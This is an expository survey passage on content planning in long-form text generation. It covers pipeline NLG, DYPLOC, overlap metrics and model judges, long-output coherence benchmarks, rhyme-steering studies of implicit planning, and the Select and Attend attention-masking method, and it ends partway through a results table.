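# Explicit content planning in long-form text generation, compared with control through attention and copying

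## What content planning is, and three ways to control a generator

Content planning is the part of text generation that determines what a text will convey and in what order. A program that turns measurements into a weather report has to leave most of them out, and a person writing a reply in a debate has to choose a few points from many and order them so that a reader can follow. Researchers in natural language generation, the field that builds such programs, have studied these choices as a separate problem since at least the early 1980s. Large language models have made the problem harder to see, because they produce fluent text without a separate planning step. Researchers who work on explicit planning study whether adding such a step would make long texts better or easier to check.

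### The classic division of the task

TEXT was an early planner, a 1982 program that answered questions about a US naval research database of vehicles and weapons. McKeown's *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* separates deciding the content and shape of a message from turning it into English. When asked what a ship is, TEXT first gathered the facts directly connected with ships. It then chose a schema, a stored pattern of rhetorical moves. The schema for definitions starts with the class a thing belongs to, then gives its properties and an example. When several facts fitted the next slot, a focusing rule selected the one most closely tied to what came before. A grammar component produced sentences only after the schema was filled, so a person could print the schema and know what each sentence would do before reading it.

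By the mid-1990s the division had become routine. Reiter's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* lists three tasks that almost all applied systems performed: deciding and structuring the content, dividing it among sentences with suitable pronouns and connectives, and producing grammatical sentences. Reiter and Robert Dale later split these into six steps, which Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) illustrates with football match reports. The match data may record every pass and foul, but the report needs only some of them. It makes sense to give the place and attendance first, then the goals in the order they were scored.

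*Content selection* means deciding which content items a text will use. A content item is one unit of material, such as a claim, a data record, or a set of names and concepts. *Ordering* means deciding the sequence of the selected items. *Realization* means putting them into words, including dividing the text into sentences, which Reiter counts separately. In the older systems, these stages formed a one-way pipeline. Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* found no feedback from later modules to earlier ones, so a poor selection could not be repaired once the wording had begun.

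### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the program appends one of them and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text $y$ for an input $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Many of the systems discussed below have two parts, an encoder that converts the input into vectors and a decoder that produces the output token by token. Attention links the two by assigning weights to the input positions for each new token, and the positions with the highest weights influence the prediction most. Developers first train such a network on large amounts of unlabelled text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of examples of the target task (fine-tuning). Several of these systems are built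 on BART, an encoder-decoder pre-trained to restore deliberately corrupted documents.

In this kind of generation, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) write in *Natural Language Generation*, one model handles all the classic steps implicitly. The model still selects and orders content, but it does so inside its activations, which is implicit planning. An explicit plan is a representation of the selection or ordering that a person can read and change separately from the text.

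### One counter-argument, three kinds of control

A small example makes the options concrete. Hua, Sreevatsa and Wang (2021), in *DYPLOC*, present a BART-based system that writes opinion text, including replies for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One of their sample replies concerns climate change denial. Besides the title of the post, the system received four content items in no particular order:

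- (a) the entity *CO2*, with the concepts *death, ensue, toll, staggering*
- (b) the concepts *leave, stop, compare, change, denialism, issue, simply, risk*
- (c) the entity *fossil fuel*, with the concepts *drive, paralyze, deal, humanity, industry* and a machine-written draft claim that coal is not a reliable source of energy
- (d) the concepts *win, consequence, remotely, dire*

The simplest method is to join the four items into one input and rely on attention. The model must then learn from fine-tuning, without any separate signal, which items to use and when. The design does not require it to use every item, and the output does not show which item a sentence came from. In the printed sample, a BART model given the items this way wrote about the fossil fuel industry and death tolls but used no concept word from item (d). Because this is a single sample chosen to illustrate a rival system,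 it shows that items can be omitted but not how often this happens.

Hard copying makes the generator reproduce given words verbatim. Some systems do this with a copy probability, which sets the chance at each step of taking a word straight from the input instead of from the model's general vocabulary. Others fix words at chosen positions and have the model fill in the rest. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes copying as a remedy for summarizers that garble factual details or meet words outside their vocabulary. Copying is an obvious remedy for names and figures, but it does much less to control an argument, because the same words can appear in a sentence that makes a claim and in one that disputes it. "The death toll from CO2 is staggering" and "Nobody has shown a staggering death toll from CO2" both contain "staggering" and "death toll from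 CO2".

With explicit selection, a component of the system chooses a content item and the language model phrases it. DYPLOC's reply covers the industry (item c), then the deaths (a), the dire consequences (d), and finally the comparison (b). In *hard selection*, each prediction depends on exactly one item. DYPLOC normally uses a softer version, which takes a weighted average of the predictions made from each item. Neither version restricts the wording. If item (a) is selected, "Emissions already kill people in appalling numbers" would be a good result, though it contains none of the item's concept words.

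Hard selection, which restricts the material a prediction can draw on, is easy to confuse with hard copying, which restricts the words in the output. A system can copy words from all four items without choosing among them, or choose one item and copy nothing. If forcing words into a text makes the prose stiff, that is therefore not evidence against hard selection, and a system that picks the right item may still get a name or number wrong.

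### What control and checking can mean

When researchers say that a method gives more control, they may mean any of several things. One is coverage, which means that all four items appear in the reply. Another is that the reply adds nothing else. DYPLOC's own sample is doubtful here because it mentions "GM risk", which is in none of the items (the model may have taken it from the post's title). A third is that the items appear in the planned order. The most demanding is intervention, where someone changes the plan and checks whether the text changes to match. If items (a) and (c) are swapped, the deaths should come before the industry; if item (d) is deleted, its sentence should disappear. A system fails this test if its generator doesn't follow the plan, even if the plan looks sensible. Hua and colleagues object to systems with a separate planning module for this reason, since their output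 is not guaranteed to follow the plan.

"Checkable" can mean that a reader can see which item a sentence came from or, in a stronger sense, that a reader can tell that the sentence states the item correctly. DYPLOC's opening sentence plainly draws on item (c), but it refers to fossil fuel industries "paralyzing the humanities", where the input had *humanity*, and it omits the draft claim about coal. When Hua and colleagues asked people to compare draft claims with the sentences the system had tied to them, only about half of the sentences followed from the claim.

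### How researchers measure the result

Most of the older experiments score a text by its overlap with a reference, meaning a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, designed for machine translation, is based on precision: the share of the output's word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so that an output consisting of "the" seven times earns credit for at most as many as one reference contains. The precisions $p_n$ for sequences of length 1 to $N$ enter a geometric mean with weights $w_n$, and a brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of outputs that are too short:

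$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ the output length. BLEU-2 counts only matching single words and pairs of words. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for scoring summaries, also counts overlapping units, and studies of generation mostly use it to measure recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words and accepts shared stems and synonyms. It gives recall most of the weight and subtracts up to half the score when the matches are scattered.

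All three compare words, and that is their main weakness. Suppose the reference is "The death toll is staggering". The formulas give these scores to a fair paraphrase and to a flat denial:

| Output | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-2 recall | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toll of deaths is staggering | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| The death toll is not staggering | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

METEOR's stem matching gives credit for much of the paraphrase, but the denial still scores highest on every measure. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to be averaged over a whole test set, where accidents of phrasing largely cancel out between systems. On Chinese-to-English translation, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human judgement was 0.964 when they ranked whole systems, but 0.331 when they scored individual segments. Even a human translator scored only 0.35 out of 1 on BLEU against four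 references. Counter-arguments can vary far more than translations, since two good ones may share no points.

Recent papers still question these scores. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, review studies that disagree even on which variant of ROUGE best matches human judgments. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) also describes the correlation between word-overlap metrics and human ratings as weak or inconsistent. A large gap in BLEU between two systems on the same test set is some evidence that they differ, but weak evidence that the higher-scoring text is coherent or true to its input.

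Human ratings measure quality more directly. Judges usually score traits such as fluency or coherence on a five-point scale, or rank several outputs by preference. The ratings take time and money to collect, which keeps samples small. Van Miltenburg and Lin also note that other researchers cannot always reproduce them.

Entailment tests check something narrower, whether the output sentence must be true if the input claim is true. A person or a trained classifier decides that it must be true (entailment), that it cannot be true (contradiction), or neither. Testing from input to output catches additions but not omissions, because a sentence that says less than the claim still follows from it. The test also doesn't measure coherence, so correct sentences in a senseless order would pass.

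Since about 2023, many studies have used another language model to rate the text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites benchmarks on which these judges' ratings correlate strongly with people's, but also evidence that the judges favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers placed first. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also reports higher scores for longer answers that add nothing of substance, which is a problem for comparisons where planning changes the length of the text.

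Long texts seem especially hard to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with experts on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens. With a plain instruction, GLM-5.1 agreed with the experts about 61% of the time on average and GPT-5.2 about 46%. Giving GPT-5.2 a rubric (a written list of criteria) raised its agreement from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of scientific surveys. A model judge's preference for one output over another therefore needs to be checked against human judgments of the same kind of text.

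### Plans taken from the answer

These experiments also inflate scores, whichever measure a study uses, because they take plans from the reference text itself, which is the easiest source. A plan obtained this way is an *oracle plan*. Hua and colleagues, for example, extracted the entities and concepts from each sentence of a human-written reply. They gave the system these items in random order, had it write a reply, and scored the result against the same human-written reply.

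The input thus reveals much of what a planner would have to work out: which points a capable writer chose, how many there were, and which concepts belong together. It also contains words that count as matches in the overlap scores. In real use, there is no reference to extract from, and a generator trained on clean plans has to cope with errors in the plans it receives.

Hua and colleagues measured part of the effect. DYPLOC's BLEU-2 on the forum replies (on a scale of 100) fell from 32.60 to 22.84 when it used additional concepts predicted by a model instead of ones taken from the reference. Even the lower score overstates how well the system would do without the reference, because the entities and core concepts still came from it. The BART model that received the same items joined together also fell, from 29.11 to 18.06, so DYPLOC still scored higher. This kind of comparison fairly tests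 which system makes better use of good material, but it doesn't show how either would perform if it had to find the material itself.

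## Why long outputs lose coherence, and how far models plan ahead

The case for an explicit plan depends largely on how well language models handle long outputs. If a model could select and order content well over thousands of words without a plan, a separate planning step might make the text easier to check but would do little to improve its quality. Researchers have measured several ways long outputs fail and proposed possible causes. Others have looked inside the networks for signs that they already plan.

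### Five symptoms

A person who asks a model for a forty-chapter novel may meet any of these faults:

- *Repetition*: the same sentences or events come back.
- *Contradiction*: chapter 30 gives the heroine a brother, though chapter 3 made her an only child.
- *Topic drift*: the prose stays fluent but moves away from the requested subject.
- *Omission*: the novel reaches its end without chapter 17, or without a scene the request called for.
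- *Stopping short*: the text ends after chapter 10.

Training a model to write at length can introduce other faults, as it did with LongWriter-Zero-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to produce very long outputs. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that the model writes about 10,000 words whether the prompt asks for 2,000 or 12,000, and that 58% of the lines in a typical story repeat earlier lines verbatim. It would still score highly on a benchmark that only counted words.

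### The 2026 study of length volatility

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) presented VOLTBench, a benchmark that sends each request five times and measures how much the outputs differ. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks scored one output per request. HelloBench and LongGenBench, both from 2024, still come up often, though the models they tested are long out of date. HelloBench, which used requests from real use, showed severe repetition even in the most advanced models of its day. LongGenBench is the name of two unrelated benchmarks. One combined existing questions to be answered in a single long response and tested that response for logical consistency, and the other tested how well models followed complex instructions in very long texts.

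VOLTBench asks for between 5 and 500 sections, with a minimum length for each, in English or Chinese. Some tasks are stories or diaries. Others are structured, such as libraries of Python functions, so that a program can check each section by running it. If the $N$ outputs have lengths $L_i$ with mean $\mu$, and the request implies a target length $L^*$, the two main measures are:

$$\text{variation} = \frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-\mu)^2} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|\mu-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

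Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Accuracy measures how close the average output is to the target length. The table gives results for a story of 100 sections, and the accuracy figures imply a target of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Mean sections | Variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2.0 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 4.3 | 26.5% | 1.7% |
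| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10.3 | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7.0 | 33.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4.3 | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 20.7 | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.0 | 45.4% | 31.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the least variation, but only because it always stopped after two sections. Across the benchmark, models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections and all of the larger ones. Some outputs ended early with a polite phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Others contained the first few sections and then jumped to the last. He and colleagues also attached requirements to particular sections, such as a keyword, a theme or the first letter of the opening word. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had such a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right.

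These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute lengths are a poor guide to what is possible now. The more lasting result may be that a small change was enough to lengthen the outputs. GLoBo, the method proposed by He and colleagues, changes only the token probabilities during decoding. It tracks the length of the current section and, once that reaches its target, raises the probability of the next section's title at the next sentence break. It also blocks the token that ends the text until the last section. With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words on average with a variation of 14%, and a model judge gave the stories the same score as the plain model's short ones (86.7%). The abstract reports a 148% gain in length and a 69% drop in volatility over "the base model", but those percentages match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with plain Qwen2.5-7B, the output grew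 about 35-fold.

### Newer models and later tests

Stopping short of the requested length was a smaller problem for the strongest models of late 2025. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words on 2,000 prompts. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 5,584. To measure contradictions, they had another model, o4-mini, extract suspicious passages, compare them in pairs and quote the evidence for each conflict. It found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, 0.31 in Gemini's, 0.52 in Claude's and 3.4 in those by MiniMax-M1, an open model.

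These counts are underestimates because the checker misses errors. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, it found 550 (two professional novelists found 171). But even if it missed half of the real contradictions, GPT-5 would average only about one contradiction per five or six stories. That rate is low for fiction, but it might still be too high for legal or medical reports, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

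In a later, harsher test, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, disabled the token that ends a text, forcing ten open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters to write 16,000 tokens of fiction. A model judge scored passages of 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. At ordinary settings, the average fell from about 5 at the start to about 2.5 at the end. The forced length matters a good deal here, because there is little left to write after a text's natural ending. When nine open models could end their texts at any point, on requests for at least 2,000 words, 90 to 93% of their outputs had no loops and stayed coherent in every passage the judge read. Scoring passage by passage misses contradictions between distant parts of a text, so even these outputs may contain some.

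### Why it might happen

One proposed cause is the training objective. In pre-training, a model predicts each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. Whatever it predicts, it is then given the correct token before it predicts the next one, a procedure called teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this reduces the pressure to plan, drawing on a 2024 paper by Bachmann and Nagarajan. For example, in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model that doesn't anticipate "accountant" may predict "a" instead of "an". Training supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict.

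Hanna and Ameisen offer this as a hypothesis, and it needs qualification. A perfect next-token predictor would also reproduce the long-range structure of human writing, because the product of the next-token probabilities is the probability of the whole text. The problem would have to come from how models learn. Long-range structure changes the best prediction at relatively few positions, and in pre-training a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning should then help, because it scores the model's own outputs. LongWriter-Zero's duplicate lines suggest that it isn't enough, though much may depend on what the reward measured.

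A second explanation is that a model cannot revise what it has already written, and every later prediction depends on it. The one-way pipelines of the 1990s had a similar limit, since they could not repair a poor selection. People often add that errors compound, though the measurements don't look much like compounding. The argument is that if each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake from which the text never recovered, only about 20% of 16,000-token outputs would avoid one. However, Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to length. That means a roughly constant rate per word, whereas compounding errors would make the rate rise. *ConWriter* (2026) even reports that some models had a lower rate in stories four times as long. In two Qwen3 models, next-token entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 12 to 19% higher in contradictory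 passages than in the text as a whole. That fits separate mistakes at difficult points better than steady decay.

Roush and colleagues show that bad tokens can ruin a text, at least under unusual settings. Raising the temperature of a model's sampling makes less likely tokens more probable. At temperature 2, sampling rules that admit many such tokens produced word salad from the first passage. In a separate test, the quality of text from three rules had collapsed by temperature 3, but it stayed normal when the researchers fixed the set of permitted tokens at temperature 1 before raising the temperature. At temperature 1, however, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Even a rule that usually permitted only one token gave the same fall from about 5 to 2.5, so bad tokens can't explain the decline at ordinary settings.

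The third candidate is attention. As the output grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of what the model can attend to. He and colleagues traced this by averaging the attention that each new token $t$ pays to the set $C$ of prompt tokens that state the requirements, over all $M$ layers and $H$ attention heads:

$$\bar\alpha^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M\,H\,|C|}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in C} A^{(l,t)}_{h,j}$$

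Here $A^{(l,t)}_{h,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$. In a diary that was supposed to have 40 sections, for about 1,500 tokens the trace for Qwen2.5-3B peaked at the start of each section. It then dropped to nearly zero, and the text began to repeat itself. The trace for Qwen2.5-7B had one abnormally large peak around token 750, just before the model skipped to the final section.

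He and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and there are two other reasons for caution. Attention weights sum to one at each step, so the average weight on any prompt token tends to fall as the text gets longer, whether or not the output fails. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a loop may draw attention to the repeated text. Distance alone seems unlikely to cause the failures. Roush and colleagues hid 16 facts in novels of up to a million tokens and asked open models for each one. With the better sampling rules, the models retrieved about three quarters of the facts at the full length, and the failed diaries were a tiny fraction of that length. Still, answering a direct question about a distant fact is easier than recalling it unprompted while writing a scene.

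Models may stop short because their fine-tuning data contains few long outputs, an explanation that He and colleagues cite from earlier work. Their own results allow a rough check. LongWriter-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on long texts, wrote 6,320 words where Llama wrote 350. Its stories also varied more in length and scored lower with the judge (66.7% against 82.0%), so the extra training increased length but somewhat reduced coherence. In the GLoBo result, Qwen2.5-7B could continue for 15,000 words without new training once the decoder stopped it from ending the text, which also suggests that a shortage of long examples may mainly teach a model to finish early.

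The last proposed cause, and the one most relevant to explicit planning, is that nothing keeps track of what the text has covered and what remains. At chapter 30, the model has only the request and the 29 earlier chapters, and it must work out the state of the story from them again at every token. The evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues found that contradictions about time and place appear, on average, about 30% of the story's length away from the original fact, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. They take this as a sign that models need better long-range memory, but two points chosen at random in a text are a third of its length apart on average, so the gap doesn't show that distance makes contradictions more likely. Confusions of narrative perspective have a much smaller gap, under 5%, and look like local slips.

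Most models contradicted themselves less when they expanded an outline, which records what remains to be written, than when they started from a bare plot idea. However, models also did better when they continued an existing opening, so any additional context may help. GLoBo keeps a simpler record, a counter of sections outside the network, and removed most of the skipping and stopping. But it also blocks early endings, so it's hard to say how much the counter contributed. The story-writing system DOME, which combines an outline with a memory, had 1.03 contradictions per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' test, about twice the rate of plain Qwen3-32B. They report no run of DOME's underlying model without the memory, so this isn't a fair test of record-keeping either.

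### Steering a rhyme from one token

A network with no separate record might still plan inside its activations. The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues' (2025) study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the Plan?* (2026), the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found activity that they identified with the word "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. They could also make the model write "green" in place of the rhyme by inserting a representation of that word.

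This work covered a few examples from one closed model, and its method requires training a large auxiliary network. Maar and colleagues developed a test that needs less compute and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They split planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later token at an early position. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. A model that represented "rabbit" early but wrote the same line regardless would be doing only forward planning.

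For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 105 first lines and set 20 aside for testing. A model reads the other 85, and the researchers average its internal state $x$ at a chosen layer and token. The difference between two such averages gives a steering vector, for instance from *-ing* to *-ight*:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

The researchers add the steering vector $s$ to the model's state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then writes the second line as usual. The results are for a favourable case, because the researchers picked the layer and position where steering worked best. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

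To test forward planning, Maar and colleagues counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme. To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model often picks a word with the right rhyme sound without seeing the first line, then the earlier words in the second line already made that sound likely. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" even if the reader doesn't know a rhyme is due.

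Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models found the correct rhyme without steering, except in two base models that already rhymed badly. In every model, the missing word had the intended sound more often than chance, and steered lines did about as well as normal ones. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher. The models seem to prepare a sound more readily than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to switch the ending between "light" and "night", they changed the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

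They ran a similar test on questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question made the other noun more common in the answers, though often still well below its normal frequency. In all 23 models it also shifted the choice between "a" and "an", which comes before the noun. A harder task gave weaker results. Asked how many keys are left when four of seven are lost, a model should continue "Now there" with "are 3". In Gemma3 27B, steering in one direction changed the verb in more than half of the cases but never changed the number. Steering in the other direction changed the verb and the number about 9% of the time each. When steering changes only the verb, it may be affecting grammar, without the model having planned an answer.

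### Planning ahead or looking back

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, but steering at the last word of the first line might only alter a cue. A model could write most of the second line without planning the rhyme, then attend to the end of the first line and choose a word that matches. Changing the state at "wing" so that it resembles "night" would change the rhyme in that model too. The number of rhymes after steering therefore can't distinguish planning from attending back to the first line, so the evidence has to come from the words between the steered word and the rhyme.

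Later work supports this doubt for some models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied a model's internal state at the line break from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's outputs, but almost never in those of Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. A simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from those two models' state at the line break, but the models made little use of that information and kept drawing on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line.

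Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyming in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the models start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break direct attention to the first line's ending and promote the rhyme. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words written under steering did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had, so the models failed the researchers' stricter test for backward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model did plan when making the simpler choice between "a" and "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

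Some models plan over a line, and larger models plan a word or two ahead when grammar requires it. Model families differ enough that calling this planning "universal" seems too strong.

### From a line to a document

Evidence of planning beyond a single line is thin. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break. On a similarity scale where an unrelated guess scored 0.20 and a new paragraph generated with the full context scored 0.82, their better method scored 0.55. Showing a model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50. In Gemma 2 9B, signs of the next paragraph's topic were faint before the break and became clear only at the break, even though the prompt named both topics.

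They also tried to recover an outline of the whole output from the state just after the prompt. The general subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal detail. A matching subject is weak evidence of a plan because the prompts listed the topics to cover. The study also did not establish that the model uses the information the researchers decoded. Ma and Rui found even less evidence of planning in ordinary prose, where their classifiers predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. This result doesn't rule out a plan for content, which might survive many different wordings, or a plan stored in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

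PLANET, a BART-based system, learns latent sentence plans through additional training, and many current models can reason in text before they write. Neither shows what an ordinary model plans on its own. For the climate-change reply discussed earlier, a researcher would look for a representation of the later point about dire consequences while the model is still writing about the fossil fuel industry, then change that representation and see whether the later sentence moved or disappeared. The steering studies have done this for rhymes, where the target lies about eight tokens ahead, and for articles and verbs in short answers, but not for the order of points in an argument.

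## Controlling content through attention: Select and Attend and PLANET

There is little evidence that an ordinary model plans a whole document in its activations, so a designer who wants control over content has to add a mechanism for it. The smallest addition is a change to attention, which leaves most of the network as it was. Systems that take this approach differ in how much of the content selection a person can see or change.

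### What attention does to content

At step $t$, the decoder has a state $d_t$ that summarizes the words written so far, and the encoder has turned each input position $i$ into a vector $h_i$. A function $f$ scores how well the two match, giving $u_i = f(h_i, d_t)$. With $n$ input positions, the scores become weights $w_i$, and the weights produce an average, the context vector $C_t$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_1) + \dots + \exp(u_n)} \qquad C_t = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_n h_n$$

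The network then computes the probabilities of the next word from $C_t$ and $d_t$. In the basic version described in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022), these probabilities are $\text{softmax}(W_1 d_t + W_2 C_t)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose each of the four items in the climate-change example had a single vector, with scores of 2 for the deaths (a), 1 for the comparison (b), 2 for the fossil fuel industry (c) and 0 for the dire consequences (d). The weights would be 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05. The decoder would predict the next word from one blended vector. If that word were "toll", the calculation wouldn't show whether it came from the deaths or from something the deaths and the industry have in common. DYPLOC avoids this by making a separate prediction from each item and then averaging the predictions.

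Even a weight of 0.99 on one position wouldn't prove where a word came from. The exponentials never reach zero, so every position contributes a little, and the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each $h_i$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that in current language models, a position's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. Shen calls attention an approximation of the alignment between input and output, which seems about right, because the weights are a useful but unreliable guide to sources.

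### A switch for every input word

Shen, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Select and Attend*, add a switch $\beta_i$ to each input position, set to 1 if the text may use that position and 0 if not. A small network reads the encoder's vectors and estimates a probability $\gamma_i$ that each switch should be on. The program draws the switches at random from those probabilities, or a person sets them by hand. The decoder then starts from an average of the selected vectors, and its attention becomes:

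$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i \exp(u_i)}{\beta_1 \exp(u_1) + \dots + \beta_n \exp(u_n)}$$

If items (b) and (c) are switched off in the example above, the deaths get a weight of 0.88 and the consequences 0.12. The decoder can't attend to (b) or (c).

In one of the paper's examples, the source is a news sentence about Sri Lanka closing its schools during a military campaign. With *sri lankan*, *closure* and *schools* selected, the model generates "sri lanka closes schools". Adding *military campaign* changes the output to "sri lanka shuts down schools amid war fears". The selection controls the content, but the model generates its own wording instead of copying.

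The mask is an explicit plan, since a person can read and edit it, but it covers only selection. It stays the same for the whole output, and the decoder's attention still determines the order. Masking a word also doesn't remove all of its influence. The encoder computes its vectors before the mask applies, so the vector for a selected word contains some information about its unselected neighbours. Shen and colleagues want this, because it makes the decoder less likely to join the selected words into an invented sentence.

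### Four ways to train the selector

The training data pairs inputs with finished texts, and nobody has recorded which input words each writer chose to convey. In principle, the model could consider every possible mask and weight each one by how well it explains the text. A sentence of 30 words has about a billion masks, however, so training needs a shortcut. Shen and colleagues compare four:

- *Bottom-up*. A rule guesses the selection, for instance by marking input words that reappear in the reference. The selector learns to imitate the rule, while an ordinary encoder-decoder trains separately without a mask. The two parts meet only at test time, and they may not fit together.
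- *Soft selection*. The probabilities $\gamma_i$ replace the switches, so a word can be 30% on. This makes training easy, but the decoder learns from fractional masks and then has to work with all-or-nothing ones.
- *Reinforcement learning*. The program samples a mask and rewards the selector according to how probable the reference becomes. The signal is noisy, since many masks are reasonable for the same input, and the selector tends to settle on a single choice.
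- *Variational training*. A second selector, $q$, sees the reference text during training and proposes masks that suit it. The ordinary selector, which sees only the input, learns to agree with $q$. At test time only the ordinary selector is available.

In any method that trains the selector and generator together, likelihood alone pushes the selector to keep every word. Masking a word the reference needs makes the reference much less probable, while keeping an unneeded word lowers the reference's probability only slightly, because attention can give that word a low weight. If the selector keeps every word, the mask has no effect and the model is an ordinary encoder-decoder.

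A common remedy is a penalty for selecting more or less than a fixed share of the input. It controls how many words the selector keeps, but not whether the choice affects the text. For variational training, Shen and colleagues change the objective instead:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim q}\big[\log p(Y\mid X,\beta)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\big|\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\gamma) - \epsilon\,\big|$$

The first term is the usual log-probability of the text $Y$ given the input $X$ and the mask. The KL term measures how much the masks from $q$, which is conditioned on the text, differ from those of the ordinary selector $p_\gamma$. It is an upper bound on the mutual information between mask and text, which is the information the mask adds about the text beyond what the input provides. If the selector always keeps everything, the mutual information is zero. A target $\epsilon$ above zero allows the mask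 to carry information about the text, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly training enforces the target. Making the text depend closely on the mask reduces fluency, because a small mistake in selection can then force the decoder to write an odd sentence.

### Results on headlines and one-sentence biographies

The experiments used two datasets. Gigaword pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, and Wikibio pairs a Wikipedia infobox with a one-sentence biography. The models were small recurrent networks with one layer each in the encoder and decoder.

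To measure the effect of the selector, Shen and colleagues sampled 50 masks for each input, generated a text from each mask, and divided the number of different texts by the number of different masks. A ratio of 100% would mean that every different mask produced a different text. They also sampled ten texts from one fixed mask and computed the BLEU score between them (self-BLEU), which should be high if the mask determines the content. Finally, people judged headlines for 100 other news texts.

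| Training | Effect, Gigaword | Effect, Wikibio | Self-BLEU, Gigaword | Judged fluent | Same mask, same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 87.9% | 40.8% | 46.6 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Soft selection | 85.3% | 70.6% | 37.2 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
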